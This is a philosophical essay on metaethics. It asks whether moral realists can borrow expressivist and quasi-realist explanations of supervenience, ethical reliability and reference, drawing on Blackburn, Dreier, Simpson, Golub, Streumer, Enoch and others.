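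A realist could accept that this match is a coincidence and deny that it matters. Bhogal defers a full reply, but describes a similar coincidence that scientists thought did matter. The faint radiation left over from the early universe has almost exactly the same temperature in regions so far apart that, on older versions of the Big Bang theory, they could never have interacted. The state of the universe just after the Big Bang would explain the temperature of each region, but cosmologists still saw the match as a powerful reason to reject those versions. Realists can reply that the temperatures could have been different, whereas basic ethical truths could not. However, Berry's example from mathematics suggests that this difference doesn't remove the need for an explanation.

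Berry doesn't try to define coincidence, but thinks we can often recognise one without a definition. On Berry's view, a realist theory has a problem to the extent that it requires more coincidences than less realist theories of the same subject. This can be a problem even if realists can explain any given coincidence. For example, they can explain why we are right about feeding babies by assuming that we are right to value survival, and perhaps explain that by assuming that we are right to value well-being, but each explanation assumes another match between our values and the truth. Berry adds that this is a reason to reject realism only if other things are equal, so realists may be justified in accepting an extra coincidence if the alternatives have worse faults.

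## Can realists borrow the expressivist's explanations?

Golub defends quasi-realists by saying that we inherited a tendency to value reciprocity and that reciprocity is good. Enoch defends non-naturalism by saying that evolution led us to approve of what promotes survival and that survival is good. These explanations of our reliability are so alike that neither gives us much reason to prefer one theory to the other. An explanation counts in favour of expressivism only if its rivals can't give it too, and the same goes for expressivists' explanations of supervenience. So we need to know which parts of their explanations depend on expressivism. To know that, we need to know how expressivism differs from realism, which has become harder to say.

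### Creeping minimalism

Moore and Ayer disagreed about whether "good" names a property and whether ethical judgements can be true. Blackburn can't describe his disagreement with realists in this way. Minimalism lets him call ethical judgements true, and similar theories let him say that they are beliefs, that they represent things as right or wrong, and that there are ethical properties. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, reports that in 2015 Blackburn agreed to all three theses by which the naturalist Richard Boyd defines moral realism.

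James Dreier called this the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004. Expressivists have to distinguish their view from its rivals in a way that preserves the advantages they claim in metaphysics and epistemology. Simpson tries only to distinguish the views, and thinks preserving the advantages is much harder.

Dreier's solution was to look at how each side explains what ethical judgements are. Suppose Judith believes that knowledge is intrinsically good. Realists will say that her belief consists in some relation between her, knowledge and goodness. Expressivists will say that it consists in a state that affects what she wants, feels and does in certain ways. They can add that knowledge really has the property of being good, but they don't need this property to explain what her belief consists in.

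Matthew Chrisman objected that this doesn't work for false beliefs. If Suzy believes that a certain act of torture is permissible, and it isn't, there is no fact of its being permissible for her to be related to. Realists can answer that she is related to the property of permissibility, but Simpson thinks it is better not to build either facts or properties into the criterion. The astronomer Le Verrier believed in a planet, Vulcan, that doesn't exist. His belief still represented the world, though falsely, and error theorists think that ethical beliefs are like this. Simpson therefore contrasts expressivism with *representationalism*, which most realists and error theorists share. The two views explain the meaning of a word like "good" in opposite orders:

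- Representationalists say that the word means *good* because it represents things as good. Some of them add that it represents things as good because it tracks goodness.
- Expressivists say that the word represents things as good because it means *good*, and that it means *good* because we use it to express certain plans or attitudes.

Expressivists can therefore accept that some people, like Maria at the care home, track the ethical truth in the modest sense that they would have judged differently if the relevant facts had been different. But expressivists deny that this tracking is why Maria's judgement is about wrongness.

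Some realists are still hard to classify. Ralph Wedgwood explains the concept *better than* by its role in guiding preferences, so that judging dogs better than cats commits a person to preferring dogs. Wedgwood is a realist, but this explanation of the judgement doesn't mention a property of being better. Dreier (2018), in *The real and the quasi-real*, allows that different ways of drawing the line suit different purposes. When comparing explanations, the claims a philosopher has to accept to give an explanation matter more than whether the philosopher counts as a realist.

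### Is there a conflict at all?

Golub argues in *Expressivism and realist explanations* that minimalists shouldn't see any conflict between expressivism and realism in general. Expressivists have to reject the view that ethical facts caused people to develop ethical concepts. But most non-naturalists reject it too, because they think ethical facts cause nothing, so accepting it can't be what makes someone a realist.

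Golub's later paper, *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism*, presses the argument against Simpson's criterion as a dilemma. Suppose a realist is someone who explains the meaning of "wrong" by a general relation of representation between words and the world. Minimalists reject such explanations for every word, including "table". On this definition, Blackburn can't be a realist about tables, though he wants to be. Suppose instead that a realist is someone who explains the meaning of "wrong" by causal tracking. Minimalists can accept such an explanation for "table", as long as they don't claim that representation in general is nothing but tracking. But then non-naturalists like Enoch don't count as realists about ethics.

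One could combine these proposals and count someone as a realist if she gives either kind of explanation. Golub concedes that this may well classify everyone correctly, but objects that it defines some realists by a theory of representation that minimalists reject. Golub thinks that minimalists who want a definition they can use within their own framework won't find one, and should conclude that expressivism is compatible with realism.

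That requirement seems too strict if the aim is to compare explanations. An atheist can say what theists believe without believing it. Simpson similarly points out that a behaviourist can understand a dualist who says that mental states are more than behaviour. Enoch believes that "wrong" refers to a non-natural property in a sense that minimalists reject. Even if he is mistaken about reference, he has to defend this commitment and Blackburn doesn't. Golub knows that realists like Enoch won't be persuaded, and addresses the argument to people who already accept minimalism.

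Suppose Golub is right, and a realist combines the two views. She will then hold that ethical sentences express desire-like attitudes and that ethical thought doesn't have the function of tracking anything. She can give all the expressivist's explanations, but only because she has become an expressivist. Golub welcomes this, and suggests that realists could share the benefits expressivists claim for their view. But those benefits would still be reasons to accept expressivism. Whether the explanations favour expressivism depends on how much of them a realist can use without accepting it.

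### Supervenience without expressivism

Realists can accept most of what Hare and Blackburn say about why we judge identical cases alike. The senior nurse may think she is reporting an ethical fact when she corrects her trainee, but she still has to teach him something he can apply to the next patient. Realists may not accept that this practical purpose gives "wrong" its meaning, but Hare and Blackburn's observations about teaching and deciding don't depend on that claim.

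Gibbard's explanation seems to depend more heavily on expressivism, because it identifies ethical judgements with plans. But someone who shares Wedgwood's approach could try to adapt it. Suppose that judging that Nora ought to swim commits us to intending to swim in her situation, and that we can't intend to act differently in situations we can't tell apart. Then we can't consistently live up to different judgements about Nora and her double. A realist can say this while holding that the judgement is a belief about a property. The adapted argument faces the same difficulty as the original, since we could express an intention for someone who *can* tell the situations apart.

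Expressivists need their own theory to conclude that supervenience is true from the fact that we are committed to it, since realists don't think our commitment to a principle makes it true. But drawing that conclusion doesn't explain why supervenience holds.

Both sides can give the ethical explanation. Atiq is an expressivist, but a non-naturalist can use the same arguments about impartiality to show that it makes no ethical difference that Fred is Fred. The two sides differ over why this holds in every possible world. Quasi-realists can say, with Franzén, that in using "necessarily" we judge other worlds by our actual sensibility. Non-naturalists can't say this, because they don't think that ethical truths about those worlds are relative to a sensibility. They have to treat the necessity of impartiality as basic or look for a metaphysical explanation of it. So expressivists have an explanation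 that non-naturalists lack, but it explains what we mean by calling an ethical principle necessary, and we still need ethical arguments to defend the principle itself.

### God's attitudes

Theists can borrow the expressivist's explanation more literally. According to Divine Expressivism, for an act to be wrong is for God to disapprove of it. Despite its name, this is a realist view, because someone who calls stealing wrong states a belief, and God's attitude makes that belief true or false.

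Blackburn argued in 1971 that if I disapprove of an act because of its natural properties, I must also disapprove of any other act I believe has the same properties. Otherwise those properties can't have been the reason for my disapproval. If this is true of human attitudes, it should be true of God's. God also makes no mistakes about the properties of acts. So if God disapproves of one embezzlement, he must disapprove of any other embezzlement exactly like it, and both are wrong.

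The theory appeals to God's disapproval rather than his commands, and this matters because arbitrary commands can be reasonable. The philosopher Mark Murphy imagines that Jane and Tom could each rescue a child from a river, but would get in each other's way if they both jumped in. Someone on the bank could sensibly order Jane to jump and Tom to stay, even though Jane was no better a choice than Tom. If nobody had given any orders, it would make much less sense to disapprove of Jane but not Tom for failing to jump.

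If this explanation works, it also answers Dreier's question to quasi-realists. A constraint on human attitudes explains only why we have to *judge* identical acts alike. On the theistic view, God's attitudes settle which acts are wrong, so a constraint on his attitudes explains why identical acts must *be* morally alike.

But theists can't borrow Gibbard's reason for the constraint. Nora can't tell Fred from Bob, so she can't plan to treat them differently, but an omniscient God can always tell them apart. Theists therefore have to assume that God disapproves of acts only because of properties that other acts could share. That assumption seems no easier to derive from the nature of disapproval in God's case than in ours, since a God who favoured Fred for being Fred would still have attitudes, even if he might be unfair by our standards.

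Theists also have to say that God's attitudes are the same in every possible world, since otherwise an embezzlement that is wrong in this world might not be wrong in another world with the same base facts. And it is unclear how they would explain why supervenience is a conceptual truth, if it is one. An atheist who has no views about God's attitudes can see that two identical embezzlements can't differ in wrongness. Theists could say that her concept of wrongness fits God's attitudes but doesn't refer to God, but they would then need to explain why that concept rules out differences between identical acts.

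The comparison still counts against Blackburn's claim that expressivism has a special advantage. His 1971 explanation depends on an assumption about what approval and disapproval are like. If that assumption is correct, it should be available to anyone whose theory gives these attitudes a suitable role, including realists who identify wrongness with the disapproval of an ideal being.

### Quasi-realism for reductive realists

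Quasi-realists avoid some unwelcome consequences of expressivism by reinterpreting what realists say. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists, who identify all normative properties with descriptive ones, can do the same. Streumer starts from a version of reductive realism that looks especially vulnerable, on which "is wrong" ascribes the property of being something the speaker disapproves of. Suppose Leo disapproves of lying and Ruth doesn't. On this view, if he says lying is wrong and she says it isn't, both seem to be saying something true. It also seems that lying wouldn't be wrong for Leo if he stopped disapproving of it.

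Quasi-realists can interpret "Lying would still have been wrong if we hadn't thought so" as expressing disapproval of lying *in circumstances in which we don't disapprove of it*. Reductive realists think that ethical sentences ascribe properties, so they can't say that the sentence merely expresses this attitude. But they can say that it ascribes a more complicated property to lying, being such that the speaker disapproves of doing it in those circumstances. If Leo has the attitude that quasi-realists attribute to him, lying has this property and what he says is true.

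They also need to explain why Leo and Ruth can't both be right. Streumer suggests that the relevant disapproval is that of the person *assessing* the judgement, who may not be the person making it. When Leo assesses their dispute, his judgement is true and Ruth's is false, and when Ruth assesses it, the reverse holds. Nobody with a consistent attitude to lying will say that both judgements are true, which is also what expressivists predict.

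Streumer then imagines two communities in which people have the same attitudes, make the same ethical claims and call the same claims true. Quasi-realism is correct about one community, and this kind of reductive realism is correct about the other. If you belonged to one of them, it seems you couldn't find out which. Asking people whether lying is wrong *because* they disapprove of it wouldn't help, since people in both communities would say that it is wrong for other reasons, such as that it undermines trust. Streumer suggests that the remaining difference between the theories may be philosophically unimportant.

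Streumer is concerned with relativism, but the method extends to supervenience and reliability. If wrongness is a matter of the assessor's disapproval, two identical acts will be alike in wrongness as long as her disapproval doesn't distinguish between them. Reductive realists therefore need the same premise about attitudes as expressivists do, and get the same benefit from it. The explanation of reliability is that people usually know what they disapprove of, so each person's ethical beliefs are mostly true by her own assessment. Quasi-realists could already explain this. The islanders who honour rank also know what they disapprove of, so the explanation doesn't show why our values are better than theirs.

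Streumer acknowledges that robust realists may draw a different conclusion. They can say that if these moves rescue even a theory that identifies wrongness with what someone disapproves of, something must be wrong with the moves. That would be bad for quasi-realists too. Either way, expressivists aren't the only ones who can reinterpret realist claims.

### Reliability and relaxed realism

Quasi-realists' answers to the reliability challenge are even easier to borrow. Neither Golub's evolutionary explanation nor the explanation through grounds requires the premise that ethical judgements are desire-like attitudes. Golub describes how a non-naturalist could give such an explanation, saying that people formed their ethical beliefs by attending to the relevant facts, reasoning well and showing the right degree of empathy, and that these are good ways of arriving at the truth.

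Expressivists then add that ethical thought doesn't have the function of tracking facts. Naturalists who think we developed ethical concepts by detecting ethical facts must disagree. But non-naturalists who think ethical facts cause nothing can accept this account of where our concepts came from. Street's adaptive link account is similar, and anyone can accept it as natural history.

Relaxed realists such as T. M. Scanlon and Ronald Dworkin seem especially well placed to borrow these answers. *I Can't Relax! You're Driving Me Quasi!* points out that relaxed realists and quasi-realists both interpret their belief in mind-independent moral properties as a moral commitment, whereas robust realists interpret it as a metaphysical one. Dworkin made fun of the idea that moral facts might act on us through a moral field. Scanlon rejects calling his realism "minimalist" because he thinks normative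 facts are already as robust as they can be.

Blackburn claimed in 1996 that Dworkin's realism couldn't be distinguished from his own quasi-realism. In *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, Kramer (2017) argues from Dworkin's side that moral realism is best understood as a moral doctrine, which he identifies with quasi-realism and distinguishes from expressivism. If that is right, many of the successes philosophers attribute to expressivists don't depend on expressivism. An ethical argument that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks, or that impartial people make better judges, is equally good whether or not ethical judgements are desire-like attitudes.

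Relaxed realists may still have difficulty saying why ethics should be exempt from demands we make elsewhere. Scanlon could say that ethics has its own standards for settling questions, and that these don't require causal contact with ethical facts. But an astrologer could say that astrology has its own standards too. We want to know what makes ethics different. Expressivists can at least answer that ethical thought has a practical function.

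Relaxed realists could adopt a similar answer without accepting that ethical judgements are desire-like attitudes. Tiefensee tries to provide such an answer with a theory on which moral words get their meaning from their role in moving us from thought to action. Someone who accepts this theory borrows the expressivist's view of what ethical language is for, but not the claim that this language expresses attitudes. So relaxed realists can accept much of what expressivists say about reliability, but only if they stop treating every question about ethics as an ethical question, because ethical argument alone can't explain the purpose of ethical thought.

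### What realists can't borrow

Robust realists think that "wrong" refers to a property that exists independently of our attitudes and helps explain what the word means. Unlike quasi-realists, they therefore have to explain how the word came to refer to that property. Metaethicists call this the problem of semantic access. It differs from the reliability challenge because people can talk about a property while being mostly mistaken about which things have it.

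Naturalists might say that "wrong" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word. Streumer explains why this can lead to relativism. If people in one community call acts wrong because the acts fail to maximise happiness, and people in another do so because the acts violate the categorical imperative, the word refers to different properties in the two communities, so two people who seem to disagree about an act can both be right. Expressivists can say that both communities use "wrong" to express the same kind of attitude, so the word means the same in both and the two people really do disagree.

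Non-naturalists can't appeal to causes to explain what ethical words refer to. As Golub reports, Enoch instead argues that we make best sense of how people use "wrong" by supposing that it refers to wrongness. For example, someone who believes that an act is wrong should intend to avoid it. To explain how our use of the word came to fit the property, Enoch again appeals to a pre-established harmony. Evolution pushed us towards certain patterns of thought and action, and these happened to match the normative facts. So Enoch relies on a match of this kind to explain both what our ethical words refer to and why our ethical beliefs are true.

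Other realists appeal to "reference magnetism", the idea that some properties are so fundamental that our words tend to refer to them even when we use the words imperfectly. On this view, "wrong" could refer to the same property for us and for the islanders, who use the word very differently. The two communities could then disagree, and realists wouldn't need a second pre-established harmony. But they would have to hold that wrongness is one of these fundamental properties, which is a substantial addition to their metaphysics.

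Quasi-realists don't need any of this. They explain the meaning of "wrong" by the attitudes it expresses, and if they are minimalists about reference, it follows trivially that "wrong" refers to the property of being wrong. This gives them an advantage over Enoch by Berry's standard, on which a theory is worse if it requires more coincidences than its rivals.

This advantage is limited, because explaining how we and the islanders can disagree doesn't explain why we are the ones who are right. Realists could also remove it by becoming minimalists about reference themselves. But they could then no longer explain the meaning of "wrong" by its relation to wrongness, and would need another account of its meaning. They could take one from Wedgwood or Tiefensee, but both explain ethical words largely by how they guide what we do, which is also the expressivist's starting point.
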